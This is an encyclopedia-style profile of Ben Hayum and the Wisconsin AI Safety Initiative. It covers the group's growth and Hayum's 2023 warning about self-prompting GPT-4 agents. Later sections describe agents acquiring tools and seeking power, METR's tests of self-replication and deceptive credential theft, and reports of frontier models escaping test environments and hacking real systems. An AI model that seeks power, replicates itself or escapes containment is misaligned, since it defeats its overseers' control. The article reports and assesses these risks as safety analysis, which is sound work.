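# Ben Hayum, founder of the Wisconsin AI Safety Initiative

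## Hayum's studies and the founding of the Wisconsin AI Safety Initiative

Ben Hayum is the founder of the Wisconsin AI Safety Initiative (WAISI), a student group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison that teaches AI safety and helps students into careers in it. The group began in spring 2023, while Hayum was an undergraduate. That spring he also published his first forum post, which warned about programs that prompt OpenAI's language model GPT-4 in a loop so that it keeps working toward a goal. He explained why the group exists in an interview for *Professors, students tackle generative AI at UW-Madison* (McCauley, 2024), which the public broadcaster PBS Wisconsin aired on 5 January 2024. The public record of his career is short, especially after that interview.

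### AI safety, field-building and the two forums

AI safety covers research, policy and teaching meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Some people in the field worry mostly about misuse, such as flooding an election with false stories. Others worry about faults in the systems, such as biased decisions or unreliability. Many worry about loss of control, in which a capable system pursues a goal its makers did not intend and they can no longer stop it. Yonatan Mintz, an engineering professor at Madison who works on the ethics of AI, told McCauley that "There's not one single standard for safety." People who say they work on AI safety may be working on quite different problems, which matters when reading what Hayum has said in different places.

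Field-building means bringing people into a field through courses, groups, events and career support. Universities are an obvious place for it because most students have not yet settled on a career. According to Georgia Tech, members of its comparable student group take up questions such as how large language models work, whether an AI's decisions fit human values, what happens if someone misuses AI in war, and how society should govern AI.

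It is harder to establish how much difference a student group makes, because some of its members would have entered the field anyway. In the discussion of *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, by Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative, one organizer estimated that fewer than about 5% of the new undergraduates who came to their group wanting to do research had no earlier exposure to technical research. Offering such students a first taste of research therefore adds little. The organizer saw more value in helping them reach a first published work on AI safety, which can bring a full-time job in the field much closer. The estimate covers only students who had already chosen research, so it does not apply to the larger number who sign up for an introductory course. Still, the right test for a group like Hayum's is to compare what its members do with what they would have done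 without it.

Hayum published his 2023 post on two public discussion sites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum). LessWrong began as a site about clear reasoning and has long hosted much of the argument over AI risk. The EA Forum serves people interested in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. It opened in 2014 with material from an earlier group blog and moved to new software with a dedicated team in 2018, according to *Effective Altruism Forum*, the site's entry on its own history. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, supports the forum.

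Neither the EA Forum nor LessWrong peer-reviews posts, though moderators screen newcomers. Hayum told a reader that these were his first posts on either site and that a moderator had to approve each one. Approval came almost at once on the EA Forum and took longer on LessWrong. He presented the piece as an attempt to start a conversation and wrote that he did not expect to have the best diagnosis or remedies yet. It is fair to read it as a student's early opinion, written quickly.

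### Who founded the group

The Wisconsin AI Safety Initiative was founded in spring 2023, according to its EA Forum page, which doesn't name a founder. ChatGPT had been released to the public a few months earlier. Hayum was a senior (a final-year undergraduate) in January 2024, so he was probably in his third year when the group started, assuming he took the usual four years.

The word "founded" comes from McCauley, a student journalist who reported for the PBS Wisconsin program *Here & Now*. She used it in both the web article and her broadcast narration. In the lines she quoted, Hayum speaks in the plural: "A group of us were like, 'OK, we should get in this.'" The web article also quotes him as saying "we decided" to set up a student group. He doesn't call himself the founder or object to the word in either version, though he may not have known that McCauley would use it.

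In the acknowledgments of his forum post, Hayum thanked Austin Witte and Akhil Polamarasetty, whom he called his fellow WAISI organizers, for comments on a draft. He wrote the post in the group's first spring, so at least three people were running it within months of its start.

None of this contradicts McCauley. Hayum could have had the idea, recruited friends and later remembered it as a joint decision, and modest speakers often say "we" anyway. No published account names a different founder. But two or three students may well have started WAISI together, and a reporter with a few minutes of airtime may have named only the one she had interviewed. The acknowledgments do not show which happened, because "organizer" describes what Witte and Polamarasetty were doing when Hayum wrote the post. They could have called the first meeting themselves or joined a week later. They also may not have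 been part of the "group of us" Hayum mentioned on PBS. It is reasonable to describe Hayum as "founder" on this evidence, but "sole founder" would go beyond it.

What first drew Hayum to AI safety is not public. On PBS he gave only the general reason that AI was "a really big deal," and he mentioned no book, course or person that had persuaded him. He opened the forum post by saying that three days earlier, at midnight, he had seen some self-prompting programs on Twitter that alarmed him enough to start writing. He was already organizing WAISI when he wrote the post, and he credited the group with giving him people to test ideas against, so his interest in AI safety began before he saw the programs, though it is not known how long before.

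### What he told PBS Wisconsin

Most of McCauley's report was about how teachers at Madison were handling ChatGPT and similar programs. Mintz explained that the programs help people who, like him, speak English as a second language, and Nate Jung described teaching writing students to make informed choices about using them. Hayum appeared near the end, as an example of students who wanted to deal with the larger questions themselves.

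He described WAISI as "a system of a student group" that could "help many students year after year into this really important field," and that would also educate people and raise awareness of the problems. McCauley wrote that Hayum founded the club to get students thinking about broader questions of AI safety in society, and that its meetings covered AI's dangers as well as its uses against problems from climate change to global health. Her summary would fit a discussion club. Hayum's aim was more ambitious, since he wanted a route into a profession that would keep working as each class of students left. On its EA Forum page, the group similarly aspires to be an "incubator for high-impact careers."

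Three risks come up in the broadcast transcript: misinformation, bias and personal targeting. Hayum named misinformation himself. McCauley introduced the other two in her narration, as "potential bias or even personal targeting," and then cut to Hayum acting out the thoughts of someone misusing AI: "I'm going to target misinformation that particularly you are susceptible to." He added that such a person would work from the target's preferences and biases. Targeting is therefore clearly his example, but it is less clear whether he raised bias as a risk. The term usually means that an AI system treats some people unfairly. Hayum may well have talked about that off the air, but the only biases in his quoted words are those of the person being deceived.

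The risks he illustrated on PBS are cases of misuse, in which AI makes it easier for someone to deceive people and to tailor the deception to each victim. In the forum post about nine months earlier, he worried mainly about control. He feared that people would build programs around GPT-4 that pursued goals with little oversight, and that these programs would come to seek more power because power is useful for almost any goal. A careless person who meant no harm could still build a program whose actions caused damage.

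In both, the danger comes from members of the public using a model that a company has opened to them, and Hayum does not suppose that the company intends harm. But a viewer who knew him only from PBS would not have learned that he had ever worried about AI systems seeking power.

That difference doesn't support much of a conclusion, because Hayum speaks only five times in the broadcast, for a sentence or two each time, in a story mainly about classrooms. McCauley chose the clips, and her full interview with him is not public. He may have talked at length about loss of control in footage that was cut, or he may not have brought it up. The broadcast does convey his sense of urgency. His parting advice to viewers was "Buckle up," whereas Mintz called these programs "just very capable tools" and the next step in helping people improve.

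### After January 2024

The next dated record with a possible link to Hayum is a University of Wisconsin–Madison events page, where the Wisconsin AI Safety Initiative advertised a 24-hour research "ideathon" starting on the morning of 1 February 2025. Students in teams of up to three were to work on problems such as fairness, explainability and adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make an AI system fail). The page names no organizer, but its contact address appears to be Hayum's.

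If so, he was still helping to run events about two years after the group began. The listing doesn't give his title or make clear his status at the university. A senior in January 2024 would normally have graduated before February 2025. Hayum might have taken longer to finish his degree, stayed for further study, or returned to help after graduating. The form might also list an out-of-date contact address.

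It is also unknown when Hayum stopped leading WAISI, or whether he led it continuously until then. William Anderson, who joined the group in September 2023, became its operations lead in April 2024 and its director in April 2025, so someone other than Hayum was leading the group by then. Anderson's résumé does not list the previous director. On his personal site, Anderson includes Hayum in a list of his mentors, thanking him, Jeremy Kintana and everyone else at WAISI for their "wisdom, guidance, and friendship." The tribute comes from a friend and includes no dates or job titles, but it suggests that Hayum spent some of his time helping younger members develop, which he had told PBS was the group's purpose.

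Hayum hoped that WAISI would work "year after year", and so far it has. In February 2026 the group co-hosted a symposium on AI and society that drew more than 150 people, Robey reported for the university in *Researchers, policymakers gather to decode the future of AI*.

Hayum's degree subject and graduation date are not public, and neither is any research program, paper or job he may have taken up since. It is therefore unclear whether he went into AI safety work himself, as he set out to help other students do.

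## The group's programs, growth and later leaders

WAISI has continued under several other leaders, as Hayum hoped, and by early 2026 it had well over a hundred members. Its effect on those students' career choices is much less clear.

William Anderson, the group's former director, gives the most detailed figures on his personal site. He reports more than 130 members, including more than 80 in advanced reading groups, and about 50 students in the introductory programs each semester. The figures date from the winter of 2025–26, since he mentions his December 2025 graduation and describes the group's February 2026 symposium as upcoming. There is no public membership count from Hayum's time for comparison.

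Anderson also describes WAISI as a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, a US tax status for charities that allows a group to take tax-deductible donations in its own name. For a student group, the practical benefit is that the organization and its money remain after the officers graduate.

### From a first course to research

A student new to the subject can start with a technical or a policy program. Anderson calls both rigorous but doesn't describe a typical week. WAISI's programs may well resemble those of a similar group that two students started at the University of British Columbia, which Lucy and Josh describe in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*. Its technical classes had about six to eight people and met for two hours a week. They read in silence for the first hour and discussed the reading in the second, with a free dinner. A separate policy reading group covered subjects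 such as the European Union's AI Act and the California governor's veto of an AI safety bill.

Students who want to go further can join an advanced reading group. Anderson writes that these groups draw members from at least 12 machine learning labs on campus, which suggests that many of the readers were already doing research when they joined. A comparison with Georgia Tech's student group also suggests this. That group received over 160 applications for its introductory technical course in 2024–25, and its organizers estimated that fewer than 20% of participants became engaged members. At that rate, 50 students a semester would give WAISI at most ten engaged members, so filling 80 places would take at least eight semesters even if nobody graduated, and WAISI had existed for only about six. Either WAISI retains a far larger share of its beginners than Georgia Tech's group does, or a good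 share of its advanced readers never took the beginners' course.

Research events let students find out whether they like the work without a long commitment. The Wisconsin AI Safety Initiative advertised a 24-hour ideathon for February 2025, which ran from Saturday morning to Sunday morning in the computer science building. It offered free meals, a separate quiet room, and gift cards of $20 and $40 as prizes. A day is long enough to frame a research question and sketch an experiment, but rarely to carry one out. Attendance figures are not public. Timing seems to affect turnout at such events. When the UBC group held a short hackathon in the week before final exams, with no mentors, two people came.

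After that, a student has to persuade a professor or an outside program to take them on. Anderson did this several times, and his path is the best documented of any WAISI member's. He joined the group in September 2023, probably within weeks of starting university, since UW–Madison's speaker biography *Anderson, William*, from May 2025, lists him as a rising junior (a student about to begin the third year). In summer 2024 he worked through the curriculum of the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, an outside course in technical skills for AI safety research. He did research in two Madison labs, including a bit over a year with Yiqiao Zhong on how language models reason. In summer 2025 he held a fellowship at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, where he studied the security of systems in which several AI agents work together. He is now a fellow of MATS, a program that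 pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, and works with a lab at Oxford. He has also written on policy, including a piece with friends on how the United States should manage relations with South Korea as export controls expand.

WAISI deserves only part of the credit for this. Anderson thanks Hayum as a mentor, but he also thanks Zhong and his advisers at Chicago and Oxford, and he writes that he has found no better way to learn the technical skills quickly than the outside course. He also had a perfect grade average, so labs might have wanted him anyway. The group gave him friends with the same interests and, by the end of his first year, a job running its operations. He later spoke as its director to business leaders and at a campus conference for IT professionals.

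### Washington and the symposium

On 24 February 2025, WAISI members demonstrated AI's dangers at the Rayburn House Office Building in Washington. The Center for AI Policy, which was pressing Congress to regulate AI, brought groups from 14 universities there so that congressional staff could try the technology themselves. Representative Bill Foster of Illinois also attended, according to the center's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025). The exhibits included AI tools that designed new viruses and produced fake audio.

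The abstract of a talk that WAISI gave that May, UW–Madison's *Present Harms and Future Risks* (2025), describes what the group had shown congressional staff. One demonstration used voice models that imitate emotional speech, which someone could use to flood emergency lines with fake 911 calls or to phone a representative's office posing as many angry constituents. Another covered the new weak points that businesses create when they connect several language model agents in their daily work. Anderson explained this problem at a Wisconsin Technology Council lunch in October 2025, as the Madison magazine In Business reported in *Keeping a close eye on AI*. He said that a single agent that deals with the outside world can compromise the whole system, and that companies should treat agents as "an untrusted insider that could try to cause harm."

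The voice demonstration resembles the targeted deception that Hayum had acted out on PBS, while the agents are closer to the subject of his 2023 post. The Washington trip therefore covered both of his public concerns, though there is no sign that he planned it.

The center's director, Jason Green-Lowe, said within two days of hosting the exhibition that he was confident it would help motivate Congress to pass legislation. There is no public account of what the staff thought of WAISI's table. The group showed the same demonstrations again in May, to the IT professionals.

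A year later, on 21 February 2026, WAISI held the AI Meets Society Symposium in Madison with the university's School of Computer, Data & Information Sciences. The morning session covered what AI was already doing, and the afternoon session covered where it was heading. Each had four short talks, a panel and workshops for a general audience. UW–Madison's *AI Meets Society (AIMS) Symposium* lists Wisconsin's secretary of workforce development, researchers from MIT and Brown, and William Anderson on the program, but not Hayum. Two members of the state assembly, the Republican Adam Neylon and the Democrat Clinton Anderson, were listed as panelists and sat on the advisory board. Neylon had appeared with William Anderson at the October lunch.

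Anderson had expected 320 people at the conference, and the event page listed a capacity of 300. Robey reported that over 150 attended, about half the expected number. People had to apply, and the organizers gave priority to graduate students among the student applicants, so the gap might reflect weak demand or strict selection. A turnout of 150 on a Saturday is good for a student group's first conference. The conference also differed from the beginners' courses in that many of its intended attendees already had careers.

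### The leaders after Hayum

Chin and Rodskog (2026) call Jeremy Kintana a former director of WAISI in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, but give no dates. Anderson thanks him alongside Hayum. Anderson was still director in October 2025, and the group had co-presidents by the February symposium, so Kintana most likely led it before Anderson. Kintana may have taken over directly from Hayum or shared the job with him for a time.

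Anaya Mandal, a computer sciences major, was one of the co-presidents. She told a local television station at the symposium that AI was "something that we can't step back from" and could do a lot of good and a lot of harm. Robey doesn't name the other co-president. Counting Hayum and the unnamed co-president, at least five people had led WAISI within about three years of its founding.

Student groups often struggle to hand over leadership. Lucy and Josh knew from the start that they would graduate after one year, and they still had trouble finding successors. WAISI has managed several handovers, with some outside help. Anderson held a 2025 fellowship for university organizers from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. That July, Open Philanthropy handed over its support for such organizers to Kairos, a smaller organization, according to *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*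 (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025). Kintana and Anderson both led WAISI after Hayum. Kintana now works at Kairos, and Anderson mentors student organizers through its new fellowship, so Hayum's idea of helping one class of students after another has spread a little beyond Madison.

These ties also make praise for WAISI harder to judge. Chin and Rodskog cite it as an example of a strong group outside the most elite universities. They may be right, but Kintana advises their project and Kairos funds it.

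### What student groups achieve

Chin and Rodskog consider university groups among the most reliable sources of people for AI safety, and they count groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. Their main evidence for the groups' reliability is a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which involvement in a university group was the most common influence on respondents' careers. The survey is good evidence that groups matter to people who end up in the field, but it can't show how often a group changes a student's plans, because it leaves out everyone who took a course and then did something else.

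Georgia Tech's group has published far more about its results than most. Khire, yix and colleagues report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that the group placed more than 15 members in paid fellowships and full-time jobs in 2025–26, which they call an outlier year. The group accepted about 170 people into its introductory courses over the same two semesters, but the two figures don't give a placement rate because at least some of those placed had joined in earlier years. Georgia Tech reported in April 2026 that members had also published 13 papers at top conferences over two years.

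Khire and colleagues acknowledge that only half of each technical class was still attending at the end, compared with 85% in policy. About 40 people joined cohorts meant to build technical skills quickly, but only two of them still work with the group. The organizers expect two of the six research projects they mentored to produce something publishable.

They also report that almost everyone in the group who completed a competitive fellowship, or seems likely to stay in AI safety, had shown an interest in the subject early on. This is the main obstacle to measuring the effect of such groups. A student who arrives at university already worried about AI might take the group's course, stay on and win a fellowship two years later. The group would count her as a success, although she might have won the same fellowship with an online course and a helpful professor. Georgia Tech's organizers advise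 other groups to pick out the most promising members and spend most of their time on them. That is probably the best way to help those members, but they are also the ones who need help least.

Individual cases suggest that groups sometimes influence whether people work on AI safety. One of Georgia Tech's organizers had dinner with a student named Parv and recruited him as an organizer over the following week. Parv later became chief of staff at METR, which evaluates advanced AI models. Another person commented under the retrospective that the group had played a substantial role in introducing them to AI safety, which they later pursued full time.

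The UBC group tried to measure its effect by asking students in its technical course to rate, from one to five, how far they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average was 3.41 from 22 answers after the first session and 3.69 from 16 answers after the last. This small rise may only reflect which students answered the second time. If the six missing students had started with an average of about 2.7, the other sixteen would have averaged 3.69 both times. Lucy and Josh know of about seven former participants who now work in AI safety, and they guess that the group influenced some of them. They still concluded that organizing a group "doesn't reliably change students' career plans."

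Georgia Tech accepted about 58 of 150 applicants to its technical course in fall 2025. The organizers admit that their selection is noisy and that they turned away several great applicants for lack of room. Some of those who just missed a place must have been about as keen and able as some who got in. If the organizers asked both groups in a few years what they were doing, comparing the answers would measure the course more fairly than any list of successful alumni.

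WAISI does not appear to have published even basic figures on what its members went on to do. The group describes its aims on the EA Forum without giving results, and Anderson's figures count participants. The two clearest outcomes are Anderson's fellowship and Kintana's job at Kairos. Both men directed the group and were presumably among its most committed members, so their careers are weak evidence about the 50 or so students who take an introductory program each semester.

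## His 2023 warning about self-prompting GPT-4 agents

Hayum published the forum post *Risks from GPT-4 Byproduct of Recursively Optimizing AIs* in early April 2023, about three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Hobbyists were already building programs that prompted the model in a loop. Hayum called this "recursively optimizing AI," and most people now call such programs agents. He argued that they could become dangerous even if OpenAI kept GPT-4 itself under control.

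### Auto-GPT and the loop

The best known of these programs was Auto-GPT, which the developer Toran Bruce Richards released at the end of March. Its stated purpose was to develop and run businesses on its own. It could search the internet, store data and generate speech, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 goes a little AGI with Auto-GPT*. On 1 April, Richards announced that it could also write and run its own code, which he said allowed it to "recursively debug, develop and self-improve." Users normally approved each action, but they could switch on a continuous mode that ran without approval, which the project's instructions warned was potentially dangerous.

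Ordinarily, a person reads a chatbot's answer and decides what to ask next. In a self-prompting agent, a fairly simple program takes that person's place. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic design and uses it to test GPT-4.

Suppose the goal is to find a password in a folder of files. The program sends GPT-4 a prompt that states the goal and lists the available actions, such as running a command or opening a web page. GPT-4 may write out some reasoning before it names an action, perhaps a command that lists the files. The program runs the command, adds the command and its result to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to GPT-4, which can now choose a file to open. The cycle repeats until GPT-4 returns an answer or someone stops it.

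GPT-4 can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the program also needs a way to handle a long history. The simplest agent that Kinniment and colleagues built dropped its earliest actions from the prompt when space ran out and saved long outputs to a file it could open later. These records are the agent's only memory of its work, because GPT-4 keeps nothing from one call to the next.

Hayum pointed out that GPT-4 was not improving itself, because its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) stay fixed however often a program calls it. Any improvement had to come from the surrounding program, through its growing record of past attempts, its saved files or its own code.

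But he also wrote that these programs get "better and better" at pursuing their goal with every iteration, which a loop doesn't guarantee. If GPT-4 writes a script, receives an error message and fixes the mistake, the script is better, but the agent may be no better at writing the next one. An agent gains something lasting when it saves a useful tool, but it can also fill its prompt with failed attempts and keep repeating them. Similarly, agents in one of the two examples near the start of Hayum's post looped endlessly and lost track of the task. A reader asked whether the self-improvement experiments were adding new abilities or only producing shorter code with fewer bugs. The difference matters because only new abilities would make an agent much more dangerous.

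### The program that built itself a web tool

Hayum's other opening example worried him more. Someone had given a program the goal of coding better plugins, which connect a language model to outside services. To help with that goal, the program wrote a generic HTTP plugin, which could exchange data with almost any website.

Hayum saw this as an instrumental goal. The web tool was useful for the assigned job and would have been useful for nearly any other. The same reasoning, known as instrumental convergence, was behind his fear that agents would come to seek power. Money, access and protection from being switched off help with almost any goal, so an agent could start seeking them even if its goal were harmless. Hayum called evidence of such behavior "really, really bad."

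The example fits the definition, but it is weak evidence of the danger. Programmers often write a general component first and reuse it, and GPT-4 had learned from a great deal of their code, so it may have just been following that practice when it proposed the web tool. Hayum didn't describe an agent that kept acquiring access its task didn't require, or that held on to access after its user objected, either of which would be much more worrying. Still, the program could reach more of the internet after this step, and its user may never have asked for that.

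### Careful labs and careless users

Hayum's broader argument applies with or without the web tool. He said the leading AI companies had stated a commitment to safety and had policies meant to uphold it, though he granted that people disagree about how well they follow through. People who use a company's model through its API need not share that commitment. He thought many of them only wanted to build something impressive, and others had never looked closely at the risks. He was certain that, among so many people, some would be irresponsible.

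He then argued that the problem would grow. An agent gets its ability to plan from the model it calls, so a stronger model strengthens every agent built on it, including those whose makers gave no thought to safety. A company could train a harmless model that someone else then used in a dangerous program the company had never seen. Hayum concluded that AI safety researchers were missing part of the problem by concentrating on the most advanced models themselves.

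He chose Richards to show how differently a skilled developer might think about the subject. Richards had written about AGI in terms of empathy and discrimination, and Hayum replied that empathizing with an AGI would not make it safe. He thought Richards was "deeply anthropomorphizing" the models. One commenter answered that some anthropomorphism is reasonable, since language models are much less alien than other kinds of AI might have been, and asked Hayum to be kind because developers were probably reading. Hayum softened his wording. The commenter also had a point about the substance, because Hayum's own view that the plugin program pursued power to serve its ends relies on an analogy with human behavior.

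His prediction that someone would misuse these programs came true almost at once. In the first week of April, a user gave Auto-GPT the goal of destroying humanity and named the result ChaosGPT. It ran a few searches about nuclear weapons and posted a tweet about one. The user acted deliberately rather than carelessly, even if it was a stunt, but Hayum was right that nobody needed a company's approval to try. The episode also showed how little such an agent could do. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* described these agents as "still in their infancy," bad at long-term planning and prone to repeating their mistakes.

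Hayum was less convincing when he wrote that the field was "totally ignoring" programs built on the leading models. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it had already reported that the Alignment Research Center had run a preliminary test of whether the model could gather resources and copy itself without help. The conclusion was that it probably could not yet. The testers, who later became the independent organization METR, had put an early version of GPT-4 in a loop much like the ones that alarmed Hayum. Other LessWrong users were also posting about Auto-GPT that week. Hayum had allowed for this by calling his vantage point "perhaps secluded."

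His argument also understates the difference between agents that run on GPT-4 and agents that run on open-weight models. A commenter on another post about Auto-GPT observed that a GPT-4 agent needs OpenAI to answer every call, so the company can stop it by cutting off the account. Nobody can stop an agent that way if it runs on an open-weight model its user has downloaded. If an agent started causing serious harm, this difference could matter more than how careful its maker had been.

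### What readers disputed

The most common complaint was that Hayum had overstated the present danger. He responded with a long note at the top of the post. He did not expect these agents to cause an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves itself faster and faster without limit, or to start making discoveries that went beyond what was already on the internet. He kept the phrase "very weak and early agentic AGI" because the agents got a fairly general intelligence from GPT-4 and would probably come to seek power as a means to their goals. He added that nobody could rule out danger, and that each more advanced model would increase it.

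The note makes his position easier to defend but changes its emphasis. Hayum originally told everyone in AI safety to stop and contemplate the consequences of what hobbyists were building that week. After the note, his main worry is what happens if companies open later models to the public in the same way. An EA Forum reader summarized the post this way, and Hayum agreed that the reader had understood his main points.

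One LessWrong reader wrote that they had tried to build autonomous GPT-4 agents, including self-improving ones, and intended to continue. They mentioned this "in case anyone wants to try to convince me to stop." Hayum had been writing about this sort of person, and this one was willing to listen. Hayum replied that he couldn't convince the reader either way and suggested reading the new note. He probably had little else to offer, since he had just conceded that he didn't know how dangerous the agents were.

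A commenter on a different LessWrong post that month raised a more fundamental objection. If a model could be catastrophically dangerous at all, the commenter expected it to be so with only a minimal self-prompting program around it. On this view, a model's real thinking happens inside the network as it produces each word, and the text it writes to itself is a much weaker kind of thought. A truly general intelligence would notice the opportunity that a crude loop gave it and find a way to make the loop work. GPT-4 had failed to do this, so a slightly better program would not help. The commenter added that if stronger and stronger models kept failing in the same way, the whole approach was probably safe.

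If this is right, Hayum's worry about GPT-4 was already out of date when he published it, because people had tried the simple loop without much success. His worry about later models would still hold, since each new release would need its own test. The commenter admitted some doubt, joking that it would be embarrassing if a trivial change to Auto-GPT made it take off the following month.

### The December 2023 tests

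By the end of the year there was much better evidence. Kinniment and colleagues at METR tested four agents. Two ran on the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023, which was almost certainly the one Hayum had in mind. The first of these could reason and run commands in a simple loop. The second could also browse the web and hand parts of a task to fresh copies of itself. The third agent used a nearly identical program with a pre-release GPT-4, and the fourth ran on Anthropic's Claude.

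The team wanted to know how close these agents were to surviving and spreading on their own. That would mean earning money, buying computing power, installing themselves on new machines and changing tactics when a plan failed. They chose 12 tasks that they thought a system capable of all this could mostly or entirely complete. The easiest was to find a password on a computer. One of the hardest was to use deceptive emails to get the university login of a student who had consented. Human overseers checked actions that could affect the outside world and intercepted the emails. They also overrode the models' refusals, because the team was measuring the agents' abilities rather than their willingness.

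Each agent attempted each task once. Of the 48 attempts, 9 succeeded and 3 partly succeeded. All four agents found the password. At least one agent placed a phone call through an online service, at least one looked up an election figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the BBC's most-read articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included setting up a Bitcoin wallet and counting the dogs in a picture.

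The agents often made sensible plans and carried out many of the steps, then failed to recover when something went wrong. In the email task, the fuller GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions. It researched someone else with the student's name, made an unconvincing copy of the university's login page, and got stuck trying to sign up for web hosting. For one of the four agents, more than half of the failures ended in a repetitive loop.

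The agents did especially badly when they had to deal with their own software. The Claude agent had to make sure that the program running it would restart after a crash. It guessed the program's location wrong, then tried to test its work by killing the program. It would have shut itself down if the researchers had not put a stand-in there. An agent that improves its own code needs to understand how that code works far better than this.

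The results also bear on the dispute about better programs around the same model. With the released GPT-4, the bare loop completed two tasks and the fuller program completed four. Both extra tasks involved reading web pages, and the team had developed its browsing tool partly on one of them. The fuller program completed none of the eight harder tasks. Changing the model made at least as much difference, since the pre-release GPT-4 completed only one task with nearly the same program. These comparisons are rough because each task was attempted only once, but they favor the commenter's view that GPT-4 itself was the main limit.

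The tests provide almost no evidence on whether agents come to seek power on their own. The bare-loop agent's prompt gave it the ultimate goal of gaining and keeping control of as many resources as possible, so any interest it showed in acquiring things could have come from that instruction.

Kinniment and colleagues judged it highly unlikely that casual users of these GPT-4 and Claude versions could come close to building a self-replicating agent without training the model further. Those users were roughly the people Hayum had worried about. But the team would not say the same of the next generation of models. They expected that better surrounding programs, extra training and larger models could each make agents considerably more capable.

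### His forecasts and what happened

Hayum wrote that he would be "pretty shocked" if there were no way to make the loops work with GPT-4. They did work on short tasks. If he meant that an agent could pursue a long task without derailing, the 2023 tests suggest he was wrong, but they aren't conclusive because METR put only moderate effort into its agents and did no extra training. Developers soon had stronger models to build on, so they had less and less reason to find GPT-4's limits.

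With those later models, the loop has worked very well. In late 2026 the best agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they can work in large teams. Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. In the 2023 tests, the fuller GPT-4 agent created a Bitcoin wallet but got stuck trying to work out how to access its credentials. The commenter was probably right about GPT-4, but wrong to suspect that the same failures might persist in much stronger models. Hayum's claim that agents would grow more powerful with each new model has proved more accurate.

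He also correctly predicted that open-weight models would come near GPT-4's level within one to two years. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, about 15 months after his post, and reported that its largest version performed comparably to GPT-4 on many tasks. The best open-weight models now come from China and are some months behind the strongest public models. American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese open-weight models, according to a congressional report covered in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). Anyone with enough computing power can therefore run an agent far more capable than the ones that frightened Hayum, and no company can cut it off.

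He expected early agents to be "all over the place very soon." Agents are now common, but they took longer to spread than he expected. He also thought people might see agents pursuing instrumental goals "everywhere" unless development slowed down. Development did not slow down, but the wide use of agents is not in itself evidence that they commonly seek power.

The contrast he drew between careful labs and careless outsiders looks less sharp than it did in 2023. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. A leading lab had trouble containing its own model, and the labs' unreleased models are stronger than anything outsiders can use. Hayum's contrast holds up better for how each group responds to a problem, because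 OpenAI noticed and stopped work for 11 days, while a hobbyist running a downloaded model might not notice and has no duty to stop.

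## His six proposals for reducing the risk

Hayum listed six options for dealing with self-prompting agents. He wrote that he was not deeply invested in any of them and had tried to include everything he could think of. Companies and governments have since tried measures similar to most of them, for their own reasons.

### Withholding the strongest models

His first option was for companies to keep their most powerful models off the API, so that outsiders could not build agents on them. Hayum called this "obviously harsh" but a good starting point. He expected withholding GPT-4 to work for only a year or so, until someone released an open-weight model of similar strength. Even then, he reasoned, outsiders' agents would be weaker than ones running on a GPT-5 or GPT-6, and people who cared about safety would probably have the stronger models.

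The closest match came in November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it kept testing.

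Anthropic's pause is milder than Hayum's option because it ends when the classifiers improve and applies only to new models. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that a separate delay in training the next model also left the current ones available. But Anthropic went further than Hayum had asked by limiting its own staff's use of a model. Johnson reported that models from several companies had escaped internal testing environments over the summer and in some cases hacked real systems.

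GPT-4 probably did not call for such treatment. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei dismissed the 2023 open letter asking for a pause as premature, because the models of that time could not act as coherent agents. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that he compared studying their risks to learning human psychology from bacteria. A pause would have cost Amodei's company money, but METR's tests of GPT-4 agents support him on this point.

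### Checking users and their code

Hayum's second option was to keep the API open under much tighter rules. OpenAI might run a background check on each customer before issuing a key. It might also require customers to submit all the code they planned to use with GPT-4, and have AI models scan it for dangerous agents before it ran. He saw that people would hide any code they expected OpenAI to flag. The only practical answer he could think of was for OpenAI to build a new software system and keep all use of GPT-4 inside it.

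OpenAI had moved in the opposite direction about five months before the post. In November 2022, it stopped making developers register their applications and said it would monitor for violations instead, according to its log of policy changes. In April 2025, it began asking organizations to verify themselves before using some advanced models. One person had to show a government ID, and each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew (2025) that this was a "baby step" and that anyone who thought a lock on the API was enough had a false sense of security.

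The current rules are somewhat stricter. A person can verify only one account or organization and may have to take a selfie to match the ID, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*. Businesses may have to supply official documents and describe how they plan to use the models. Customers who fail verification keep the access they already had, so the check protects only particular models and features.

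Anthropic asks for an ID and sometimes a selfie in a few situations, such as when someone wants certain capabilities. *Identity verification on Claude*, from Anthropic, explains that an outside company, Persona, holds the images and that Anthropic can view them when reviewing an appeal. A privacy policy that took effect in July 2026 also covers a facial geometry template (measurements of the user's face). A spokesperson said this part applied to a small number of flagged accounts whose owners could use it to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026).

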